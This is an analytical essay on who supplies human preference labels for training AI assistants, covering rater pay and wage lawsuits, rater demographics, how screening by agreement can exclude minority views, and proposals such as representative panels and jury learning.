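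Some people took the lower rate. One contractor quoted in Wilkins's *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage* said they had needed "the guaranteed income, even if it's demoralizing". This is a reasonable choice if the alternative is irregular work, since 30 steady hours at $16 pay $480 a week, while 15 uncertain hours at $21 pay $315.

A 24% pay cut is most likely to drive away the raters who can easily find better work, and in specialist fields these will often be the best ones. A vendor can truthfully tell its client that experienced people staff the new project even after losing many of its strongest raters.

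Unpaid preparation also reduces a rater's real hourly pay more on short projects. Suppose a rater spends ten unpaid hours on interviews, reading and practice tasks, then earns $21 an hour. If the project lasts 200 hours, the real rate is $20 an hour. If the client cancels after 20 hours, it is $14. A rater who has been through this before has good reason to skim the guidelines on the next project. OpenAI's paid practice in 2020 removed that incentive.

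### The wage lawsuits

Most of the legal disputes are over whether raters are employees or independent contractors. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that it does not control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business doing that kind of work. Employees, unlike contractors, are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and breaks.

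Steve McKinney, a former Scale rater, sued the company in December 2024. He alleged that Scale docked pay when tasks ran longer than its estimates and moved people to lower-paying projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million. According to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, a San Francisco court gave preliminary approval to the settlement, which covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Scale settled without admitting liability, so no court decided whether its raters were employees.

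Surge AI faces similar claims. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports that the complaint accuses the company of a "major windfall in labor costs". Clarkson Law Firm, which brought this suit and one against Scale, lists unpaid training time among the claims in both on its page *AI Taskers and Trainers*. In May 2025, however, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale on the same day that a former employee filed another wage suit against the company, according to Gazetteer SF.

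These cases give a vendor that wants to keep calling its raters contractors a reason to teach them less, because the detailed instructions, regular feedback and fixed schedules of a good training program are also evidence that the company controls their work. Teaching them less would probably not help much in California, where a company has to prove all three points and a firm that sells labels would struggle to show that labeling is outside its usual business. The simpler solution is to hire the raters as employees and pay for their training and waiting time, which would raise the price of every label.

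The largest pending claim is against Mercor. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports that a proposed class action filed in a Texas federal court in May accuses the company of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that Mercor asked the judge in June to send the dispute to arbitration. Arbitration usually requires each worker to bring a claim alone, and few people would do that over a few hundred dollars of unpaid onboarding.

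## Who ends up in the rater pool, and how that changes the labels

Country filters, entry tests and pay rates determine who produces preference labels. Outsiders can check the makeup of the rater pool for only a few projects, because the best-known developers have published almost nothing about their raters' backgrounds since 2022.

### Three early projects

OpenAI surveyed the raters on its 2020 summarization project and later those who worked on InstructGPT. Anthropic surveyed both groups behind its 2022 dataset, the regular "select" workers and the wider group of MTurk Masters. All the surveys were anonymous.

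| | OpenAI summaries | InstructGPT | Anthropic, regular group | Anthropic, wider group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 21 | 19 of about 40 | 28 of about 30 | 115 |
| Nationality | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | Not reported, US-based | Not reported, US-based |
| White | 43% | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Women | 62% | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| Age | 43% in their twenties | 74% under 35 | 46% under 35 | 25% under 35 |
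| University degree | 85% | 89% | 71% | 64% |

These percentages come from very few people. InstructGPT's nationality figures are consistent with 18 answers, four of them from Filipino raters. The true Filipino share could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the raters who didn't answer were Filipino, to about 65%, if all of them were. Anthropic's regular group is much better documented because 28 of about 30 people answered, so the White share must be between about 63% and 70%.

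Survey categories can also misrepresent where raters come from. Ten of InstructGPT's 19 respondents called themselves Southeast Asian, but only four were Filipino, the only Southeast Asian nationality listed. The ethnicity table has no South Asian option, so the Bangladeshi and Indian raters probably chose Southeast Asian. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their raters "mostly come from the US or Southeast Asia", although only seven of the 18 who gave a nationality were American or Filipino. Chalkidis mistakes ethnicity for location in describing 53% of the raters as based in Southeast Asia.

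The table also counts raters rather than labels. MTurk workers supplied most of the labels from Anthropic's regular group, and if they resembled the wider MTurk group, those labels came from an older and whiter set of people than the table shows.

### How recruiting rules shape the pool

Anthropic required its MTurk workers to be in the US and have the Masters qualification, and its rater pools largely reflect those filters. Nobody in the wider group reported being under 25, which one would expect if Amazon had stopped awarding the qualification years earlier, as workers say. The regular group, which included Upwork hires who didn't need the qualification, was younger and less White.

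Eighteen InstructGPT raters had ten nationalities among them, so a strict country filter is unlikely. Upwork and Scale AI both reach freelancers in many countries, and at least 96% of OpenAI's prompts were in English. A worldwide search for English speakers will find many people in the Philippines, where English is an official language. Americans made up 45% of respondents in 2020 and 17% for InstructGPT, but with so few answers the drop could be due to chance.

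Pay probably also affects who joins the pool. An hourly rate of $15 is a modest wage in Ohio but a very good one in Dhaka, so a single worldwide rate will attract more and better-qualified applicants from poorer countries. Vendors that set pay by country, as Scale's Outlier does, weaken this effect.

Language rules can exclude most of a global pool. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 31,250 human ratings and comparisons, and admitted only people whose first and primary language was English. Judging by nationality, most of InstructGPT's respondents would have failed that requirement. Writing tests may favor graduates, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI tested InstructGPT's candidates on writing and ended up with 89% graduates, compared with 85% on its 2020 team, which it selected for speed and agreement.

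### What developers disclose now

Chalkidis graded how fully the public documents for six model families answered ten questions about alignment, from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete information). Early GPT, Claude and Llama models scored well on some questions, but scores fell sharply for later models in those families. Of the papers surveyed, only the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's 2022 paper report rater demographics. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not publish where its raters lived.

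Google's report on the first Gemini models states that the company considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but doesn't specify whether preference labeling is one of them. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 state that data work platforms engage and manage the people who select preferred outputs. Its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the work similarly. These statements don't describe the raters themselves.

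Public datasets now come with much more detail. NVIDIA published the countries of its HelpSteer3 raters, and two academic-style datasets discussed below link each label to a rater's background. Developers of commercial assistants could release similar totals without identifying anyone. The most useful would be the share of labels, rather than raters, from each country, language and vendor, and the share of candidates from each country who passed the screening test. Vendors already know from identity checks where raters live and how old they are, but they would need a voluntary survey to learn raters' ethnicity.

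### Whether groups label differently

The most direct test is to have people from every group label the same items. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had US raters judge the safety of the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and people trying to provoke it. They wanted 120 raters, ten in each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. They recruited 123 and removed 19 for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

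The pool ended up less balanced than planned. Of the 104 remaining raters, 49 were Gen Z, although the design called for 40. Thirteen identified as multiracial, which was not one of the four groups. Raters reported their own demographics after finishing the work, so they may not have described themselves as the recruiters had.

Which group agreed most depended on the measure. On a standard reliability measure, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. On a simpler measure, the share of a group that picks its most popular answer, White raters scored highest and multiracial raters lowest. The simpler measure gives high scores to a group whose members nearly always give the same common answer, such as "safe". It also gives small groups higher scores by chance. For example, if two people each toss a coin, the more common result has an average share of 75%.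 Because there were only 13 multiracial raters, their low score is more notable.

These results do not establish that the groups gave different answers, since two groups can agree equally strongly on the same answer. With 25 White and 21 Asian raters, a gap between the groups on any one conversation would have to be about 29 points to be distinguishable from chance, although averages over 350 conversations can reveal much smaller gaps. Aroyo and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Goyal and colleagues, who found that African American or LGBTQ raters rated toxicity significantly differently from raters in neither group.

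In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific to study preferences among chatbot answers. The pool included samples matched to the UK and US censuses on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants talked with 21 language models about subjects they chose and used a slider to score up to four models' first responses.

The ranking of the models varied by region. LLaMA-7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, Mistral-7B rose seven in Africa, and PaLM 2 dropped four in the US. But random samples of 100 people also produced very different rankings, so some of the regional shifts are probably due to chance. Others may reflect what people asked about. Kirk and colleagues tested for links between participants' backgrounds and the subjects they raised, and found that 11% were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce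 about 1%. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, for example, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. In projects like Anthropic's, where raters write the prompts, the rater pool therefore affects which comparisons are collected as well as which responses raters prefer.

The researchers also simulated letting different panels each choose their favorite model for everybody, then measured how much the wider population liked the choice. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a worse model. In the US sample, panels of 100 men chose worse models for the population than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 White people did at least as well as mixed panels for the population overall, but worse for non-White participants. Even the most popular model won only about 45% of the time when it appeared alongside other models. InstructGPT's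 team of about 40 raters was close in size to the panels of 50, so its size alone may have made the model worse for the wider population. However, the panels chose among finished models, while OpenAI's raters each made many comparisons to train one.

### Differences within groups

Preferences can vary much more within a country than between countries. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked one of four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. Three responses covered the two ends and the middle of a dimension of values, such as traditional versus secular, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model.

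In all five countries, most people's average choices fell near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction. A developer that hired 100 Brazilians would therefore get a wide range of views rather than a single Brazilian one.

A small gap between groups can change which answer the labels favor. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer the longer of two answers, and the groups are equally large. The variance between the groups is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the total variance in choices is 0.25, so group membership explains only 1% of the variation and would hardly help predict a rater's choice. But a reward model trained only on the first group would score the longer answer 0.2 higher than the shorter one, and a model trained only on the second would score it 0.2 lower. If 80% of one group and 70% of the other had preferred the longer answer, both models would have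 favored it despite the same ten-point gap.

Two recent papers report little effect of demographics. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two actions in everyday situations, with ten raters per situation. All the recorded demographic groups chose actions that displayed a given trait at similar rates. These rates are averaged over many situations, so groups could still have disagreed about particular ones. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) notes that an earlier system for predicting individual ratings beat text-only models but did not benefit from demographic information. The paper explores whether a model designed around demographic groups can do better.

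Individual raters are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants repeated 75 comparisons and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them, with a margin of error of about 11 points. They chose the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first marked it "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had first marked it "slightly better".

Ignoring ties, we would expect a 68% repeat rate from raters who depart from their settled preference one time in five, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two such raters with identical tastes would also agree on only 68% of comparisons. Disagreement between raters from different groups should be compared with that baseline before anyone attributes it to background. The same noise would also shrink a ten-point gap in settled preferences to six points in the labels.

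Some of this inconsistency may not be random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can change how the same rater judges, and proposes a way to audit labels for this. For example, if raters favored shorter answers at the end of a long shift, the vendor's schedule would affect the reward model, and a table of rater demographics would not show it.

### From raters' views to models' views

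An influential 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback tended to reflect the opinions of liberal, high-income, well-educated Americans, according to Chalkidis's summary. Models without this training were closer to the views of moderate, lower-income people. Those models are now several generations old, and comparing models cannot separate the raters' influence from that of the instructions they followed. The raters' own politics are a doubtful explanation, since only three of the 18 raters who gave a nationality in InstructGPT's survey were American.

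Later tests found a similar lean in models from many developers. Chalkidis and Brandl reported in 2024 that Llama models sided more with liberal, pro-EU positions than with conservative or Eurosceptic ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested 21 models on the prompts from its five-country survey. In English, nearly all of their answers favored secular values and personal autonomy over tradition and security, but only 41% of people's scores matched that position. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. Since the lean is so widespread, it may come from something the developers share, such as similar web text or guidelines, more than from any one group of raters.

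Diverse raters also can't choose a response they aren't shown. When models wrote sets of four responses in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a response with traditional values and 30% included one that emphasized security. To test the effect on training, the researchers had a language model choose whichever response better fitted a target value. With ordinary responses, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict. When the prompt asked one model for four responses with different values, the fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of the time. Hiring more raters with traditional values would therefore achieve little if the responses they saw all expressed the same values.

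*PLURAL* (2026) suggests that recruiting from the right country isn't enough either. It criticizes PRISM for leaning heavily toward Western countries, and reports better results with its own data than with Community Alignment, the dataset from the five-country study. PLURAL had fewer examples for both India (18,096 against 53,988) and Brazil (18,157 against 32,648), so size doesn't explain the gains, but differences in the prompts or in how people answered them may.

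### Hiring by demographic group

Ouyang and colleagues don't name the law that kept OpenAI from hiring contractors on demographic criteria. In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from selecting workers by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but it protects employees, and vendors treat most raters as contractors. Section 1981, a federal law from 1866, covers contractors too because it guarantees people of all races the same right to make contracts. It doesn't cover sex or age, but some state and city laws do. Wanting a balanced team is not a general defense, so a developer could face a claim for rejecting a White applicant to make room for a Black one, or the reverse.

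Researchers nonetheless routinely fill demographic quotas, as Kirk and colleagues, Aroyo and colleagues and YouGov all did. The usual reasoning is that study participants are not filling a job. They give informed consent, take part briefly and provide information about people like themselves, so their background is part of what the study measures. PRISM, for example, had ethics approval and paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. But those participants were rating chatbot responses for money, just as raters do, and Section 1981 has no exception for short contracts. It is unclear how a court would treat a company that recruited paid raters this way, and the argument would be much weaker if the company kept them working for six months.

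A developer can lawfully widen its pool without choosing individuals by group. It can advertise in more countries and drop requirements the work doesn't need, such as English as a first language. It can also test for the knowledge it wants instead of using ethnicity as a stand-in. A test of Tagalog insults is open to anyone who can pass it, and gives stronger evidence than asking candidates which groups' sensitive speech they can recognize, as in the InstructGPT screening. Comparing groups' pass rates would show whether a neutral-looking test mostly excludes one group. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb that flags a test if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's.

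Another option is to hire openly and balance the data afterward. Community Alignment built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity from 2,215 of its 3,603 raters. This requires linking each rater's labels to their background, with their consent, so it can't be done with an anonymous survey like OpenAI's. Weighting the labels wastes less data than leaving some out, but it can't add views that the pool lacks. Anthropic's regular group included one Black respondent out of 28, or 3.6%, compared with about 13% of the US population. To match that share, each of that person's labels would have to count nearly four times, and one person's preferences would still be representing millions of people.

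A developer can also keep its training team and check the reward model with a demographically matched study. At PRISM's pay rate, 300 people for 70 minutes each would cost £3,150 before fees. A census-matched US sample of that size would include about 39 Black participants. If each made 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM, the study could estimate the reward model's accuracy for Black participants to within about four percentage points at best. If that accuracy were much lower than for other groups, the developer would know to recruit more Black raters next.

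## Whose judgment a selection rule treats as correct

When a reward model predicts one group's preferences badly, the developer has to decide whether that is a fault. The model may be working as intended if the goal was to copy the judgment of the developer's researchers, but if the goal was to learn what the public finds offensive, the developer hired the wrong raters. Coyne describes three roles that raters can fill and argues that each calls for a different selection rule.

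### Three roles for raters

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' own judgment. In the evidence role, they tell the designers something they don't know, such as whether a dose is safe or whether a community finds a phrase insulting. In the authority role, raters decide what the model should do, acting as a "mini-legislature" for the people it affects. A representative's answer counts because of whom that person represents, even if the designers think it is wrong, whereas an expert's counts because it is probably right.

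| Role | Whom to admit | What counts as an error | Is agreement a sensible test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who can predict the designers' choices | A choice the designers would reject | Yes, agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | A false judgment, even one the designers share | Yes, against verified answers |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Misreporting one's own view, or misjudging the community's | Not for a sample; for informants, only against a survey of the community |
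| Authority | A random or representative sample of the people affected | A careless or insincere answer | No |

Coyne's second condition for the authority role is that the company must agree to be bound by the raters' verdicts. If it can discard any verdict it dislikes, the raters are acting as advisers.

The wording of the question also determines whose judgment a rater gives. Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a song that contains a slur, and one response prints the word while the other masks it. A rater may know that company policy favors masking, think that most people wouldn't mind the word, and believe that the assistant should print the lyrics as written. That rater would honestly give different answers to "Which best fits company policy?", "Would most people find this offensive?" and "Should the system be able to produce this?" If asked only which response is better, the rater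 has to guess which question the developer meant.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

Ouyang and colleagues write that with InstructGPT "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and through them to OpenAI's. They add that the raters' preferences also shaped the labels and that OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts. For most of the project, those customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, which skewed the group toward the company's networks. The researchers do not claim that any of these people are the right source of preferences.

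Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, which fits the agreement tests but fits the instructions for the final evaluations less well. Those instructions give raters rules for weighing helpfulness against truth and harm, but the guiding principle for borderline cases is to ask which response the rater would rather receive from a customer assistant. Raters therefore applied OpenAI's standard to the clear cases and their own taste to the borderline ones, where they most need to know the researchers' judgment if their job is to extend it.

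According to Coyne, unclear instructions cause fragmentation, in which some raters try to guess the company's view, others report their own, and the reward model learns a mixture. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters agree with one another so little, but the evidence for that is weak. In OpenAI's summarization project, the researchers knew exactly whose standard they were applying, yet they agreed with one another only 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's raters did. However, summaries raise fewer questions of value than InstructGPT's prompts, so confusion about roles could matter more for InstructGPT.

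In Anthropic's 2022 paper, by contrast, Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They also did not filter raters on agreement, so Coyne reads the project as an example of the evidence role. But the researchers also discussed hard cases with their regular raters on Slack. Coyne objects that this dilutes the raters' independent judgment, but acknowledges that it may have been necessary in practice.

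Whether Anthropic's expanded guidance did any damage depends on what the researchers told the raters. Much of the guidance is factual, such as the point that the assistant has no internet access, so a web link is probably invented and a promise to look something up is false. Raters who know this can judge responses more accurately. Other parts settle questions of value, for example that the assistant should always be polite and friendly and refuse highly inappropriate requests. On those points, raters no longer decided for themselves what "helpful" meant.

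Raters may need some discussion before they can provide any evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A reward model fitted to all three averages the answers to three different questions. Showing raters the same comparison twice would not expose the problem, because each would answer consistently. Discussion that settles what the word means makes the labels easier to interpret, but if it also settles which response wins, the researchers' opinion replaces the raters' evidence.

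Coyne calls it self-defeat when parts of a labeling process work against one another. The criticism applies most strongly to OpenAI's flagging test, which was meant to find people sensitive to many groups but scored them on agreement with the researchers' own labels. Coyne calls OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases minor, and neither company measured how much harm they did.

### Who should decide

The best argument for treating the designers' judgment as correct is that someone has to answer for the product. If an assistant tells a patient that ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets, the company should not be able to blame the raters. Coyne adds that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks. This argument is most persuasive for matters of style, such as whether the tone is excited or neutral.

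The best objection to screening for agreement is that it lets a company present its own view as "human feedback". Coyne borrows the term "agency laundering" from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham for something close to this. The company hires people who already agree with it and then describes their choices as independent, so responsibility appears to move to the raters while the company keeps control. Ouyang and colleagues largely avoid this objection because they said whose preferences they were following. It applies more to a company that reports only that people on data platforms chose the preferred responses, without explaining how it chose those people.

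Disclosure addresses the complaint about honesty, but people who had no say in the standard still have to live with it. An organization can also be accountable for its raters' work without choosing only raters who agree with it, just as a hospital is responsible for its doctors' mistakes without hiring only doctors who share the managers' medical opinions.

**Experts.** Where a question has a correct answer, the case for experts is partly mathematical. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, holds that if voters err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right. The opposite holds when each voter is more likely to be wrong. If a confident tone misleads lay raters so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time. Hiring more of these raters makes the label worse,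 while one expert, such as a pharmacist, could correct it.

Facts alone seldom determine which response is better. A pharmacist knows that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. But whether the assistant should tell the user not to take it or explain the risk and let them choose depends partly on how much caution people want from a chatbot. Whoever decides which questions are about facts and which are about values therefore has considerable power.

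Coyne's own sorting is open to challenge. Coyne would consult the public on whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The result is a matter of fact, but Coyne holds that refusing to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. A critic could reply that this lets a majority stop an assistant from making a true statement.

**A representative sample.** No one has expertise on contested values that would justify deferring to their judgment, and an assistant affects many people who never chose to use it. Random selection gives everyone affected an equal chance of a say. Coyne also cites the philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to jurors. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

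Ghafouri and colleagues raise the most serious objection, that many people may have no settled preference to represent. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse in which people gave essentially random answers on some issues when asked the same political questions months apart. They also cite experiments in which people chose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate". If a panel's verdict depends on such wording, whoever writes the question has much of the authority that the panel is supposed to have.

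A developer can reduce this problem by allowing "no opinion" as an answer and repeating questions in different words. Dropping everyone who wavers, however, would make the panel less representative, and the developer would still choose the questions and pay the panel. Coyne replies that an organization can bind itself, as governments do when they create independent agencies. None of the labeling programs described in earlier sections bound the developer to its raters' verdicts. In the closest example Coyne gives, Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group writes principles, and a language model, rather than raters, applies them to responses.

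### How a 75% cutoff removes a minority view

Suppose 100 people apply to be raters, and 30 of them hold a minority view on a set of sensitive prompts. These prompts make up 40% of the screening test, and the developer's researchers wrote the answer key. The cutoff is 75% agreement with the key, as in InstructGPT's screen.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 70 | 30 |
| Agreement on ordinary items | 80% | 80% |
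| Agreement on sensitive items | 80% | 40% |
| Agreement overall | 80% | 64% |
| Pass a very long test | 70 | 0 |
| Expected to pass a 50-item test | 57 | 1 |

The minority's overall score is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%. On a test long enough to remove luck, no minority candidates would pass the cutoff, so their share of the pool would fall from 30% to zero. On a 50-item test with 30 ordinary and 20 sensitive comparisons, a minority candidate has about a 3.5% chance of reaching the required 38 matches, compared with 81% for a majority candidate, so the minority's share falls to about 2%.

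The pool then looks better by the developer's own measure. Average agreement with the researchers on sensitive items is 68% among all 100 candidates and 79% among those who pass, although nobody's judgment has improved.

An overall score also hides why a candidate failed. A careless candidate who matches the researchers on 64% of both ordinary and sensitive items gets the same total as a minority candidate who does well on ordinary items but falls below 50% on sensitive ones. Scoring the two kinds of item separately distinguishes the two candidates. A match rate well below chance suggests that the candidate is consistently applying a different standard.

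The minority's expected score depends on the share of sensitive items in the test. If that share is *s*, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.4*s*, which falls below 75% when *s* exceeds 12.5%. About 7% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model were sensitive. At that share, minority candidates would average 77% and many would pass. A developer that includes many sensitive prompts in its test because it takes them seriously would therefore exclude far more of the people who judge them differently.

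Whether the exclusion is a mistake depends on the raters' role. For extension, the screen works as intended. It also works for the evidence role if the sensitive prompts concern vaccine safety and the minority is wrong about the facts. But if the prompts ask which jokes about religion are acceptable and the raters are supposed to represent the public, the screen excludes dissenters whose views should count.

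### Separate screens for facts and values

The simplest remedy is to test agreement only on items with a verifiable answer. In the example, a test of 50 ordinary comparisons would pass about 57 majority and 24 minority candidates, which keeps the minority's share at 30%.

This fits Coyne's main recommendation to split labeling into separate dimensions and choose the appropriate role for each. For the ibuprofen question, pharmacists could judge accuracy and the company's own staff could judge tone. The developer would then have to decide how much weight to give each in the final score, and Coyne acknowledges that this again raises the question of whose judgment to follow.

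On value questions, the developer still needs to catch raters who aren't trying. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used attention tests, which made up 9.4% of the training tasks, and had internal auditors and the vendor's managers grade raters' written explanations as high, medium or low quality. A rater who preferred an unpopular response could pass by explaining why. Auditors may be harsher on explanations for views they dislike, so the developer should compare the grades given to raters with opposing preferences.

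Agreement among raters is a poor substitute for such checks. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods that score raters only from their labels. They applied the methods to the DICES safety ratings and a survey of MTurk workers' opinions, two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers, and removed the lowest scorers a few at a time. On DICES, two of the methods identified spammers slightly better than a baseline that removed nobody, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of raters. On the survey, no method did better than the baseline. Once a method removed more than about 5% of raters, the average label moved further from the average among genuine participants.

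The methods failed partly because they assume that spammers answer randomly. Most of the real spammers were indistinguishable from honest raters, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with other people fairly often, so an agreement filter can keep that person and drop a thoughtful dissenter. The finding about repeated answers is partly circular, though, because the DICES researchers had excluded some people for giving every conversation the same label. Fleisig and colleagues also note that suitable data are scarce, since most projects discard their spammers' answers.

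### Several answer keys

A developer that also wants to test judgment on sensitive items could use more than one answer key. In the example, members of the minority would write a second key for the sensitive items, and a candidate would pass by matching either key. If minority candidates match their own group's key 80% of the time, they pass as often as majority candidates. A second key also gives careless candidates another way to pass, although someone who guesses on all 50 items would still almost never reach 75%.

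The developer has to choose which groups get their own answer key. Some dissenting views rest on experience the researchers lack, while others amount to approval of abuse, and a policy of honoring every minority view would accept both kinds.

Even after admitting minority candidates, the assistant's developers may find that it never reflects the minority's view. Minority candidates can match their own key 80% of the time and the researchers' key 40% of the time only if the two keys give opposite answers on about two-thirds of the sensitive items. On those items, 80% of the majority and 20% of the minority choose the researchers' answer. If the minority is 30% of the pool, that answer gets 62% of the labels, so the reward model still scores it higher. The gap is 0.49, compared with about 1.3 when the 75% cutoff has removed nearly all of the minority. Even with the smaller gap, reinforcement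 learning may make the assistant give the researchers' answer nearly every time.

To do better, the developer has to know what each group thinks about each item, and that requires many labels. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical method for estimating a minority's opinions separately from spam. In its simulations with 10% spam, the smaller the minority, the more labels each item needed. Part of the reason is that a small group often has no rater on a given comparison. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had one rater, but even with three drawn at random, 34% of comparisons get no rater from a group that makes up 30% of the pool. For a group that makes up 10%, the figure is 73% with three raters and 21% with 15.

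### Jury learning

Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to a minority's preferences when a response particularly affects that minority. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that lets a developer set such weights openly. They started with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. They then trained a model to predict how each rater would score a new comment.

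The developer then fills 12 jury seats by specifying, say, six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description and predicts how each juror would score the new comment, so no person rates it. It then averages the scores within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

The new system's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everybody. The improvement was largest for the groups whose ratings the standard model predicted least accurately. The average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian raters. A version given only each rater's demographic groups had an average error of 0.81, so most of the gain came from learning about individuals. A jury chosen only by race and gender may therefore leave out a minority whose members share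 a view but not a background.

Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyze had 2.9 times the share of non-White members in the original data and changed about 14% of the decisions. The comments whose decisions changed tended to be more divisive. Pairs of raters disagreed on 46% of them, compared with 37% of the rest.

Coyne cites jury learning as an example of the authority role. Jury learning meets Coyne's conditions for that role poorly, because the developer picks the jury and can change it after seeing the results. The system also calculates the smallest change in jury membership that would reverse a verdict.

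In the worked example, 80% of the majority prefer one response and 80% of the minority prefer the other. A 12-person jury with four minority members favors the majority's choice by 60 to 40. With six it is a tie, and with seven the minority's choice wins. The developer's judgment now goes into choosing the jury's makeup instead of the correct answers, and outsiders can see that choice if the developer publishes it. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing it and letting the people affected object, as lawyers in US courts can challenge the removal of a juror.

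They also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions, and insist that the organization deploying the system remains responsible. Their tests covered only the toxicity of comments. Comparing two long answers from a chat assistant requires a model to predict much more about each rater, and errors would matter most for small groups with few labels.

Jury learning cannot make up for a screen that has already excluded the minority. In the worked example, only one minority candidate would be likely to pass the 75% cutoff. The system does not allow juries to include a group with too few raters in the data, so the developer would have to recruit the people its test had rejected.
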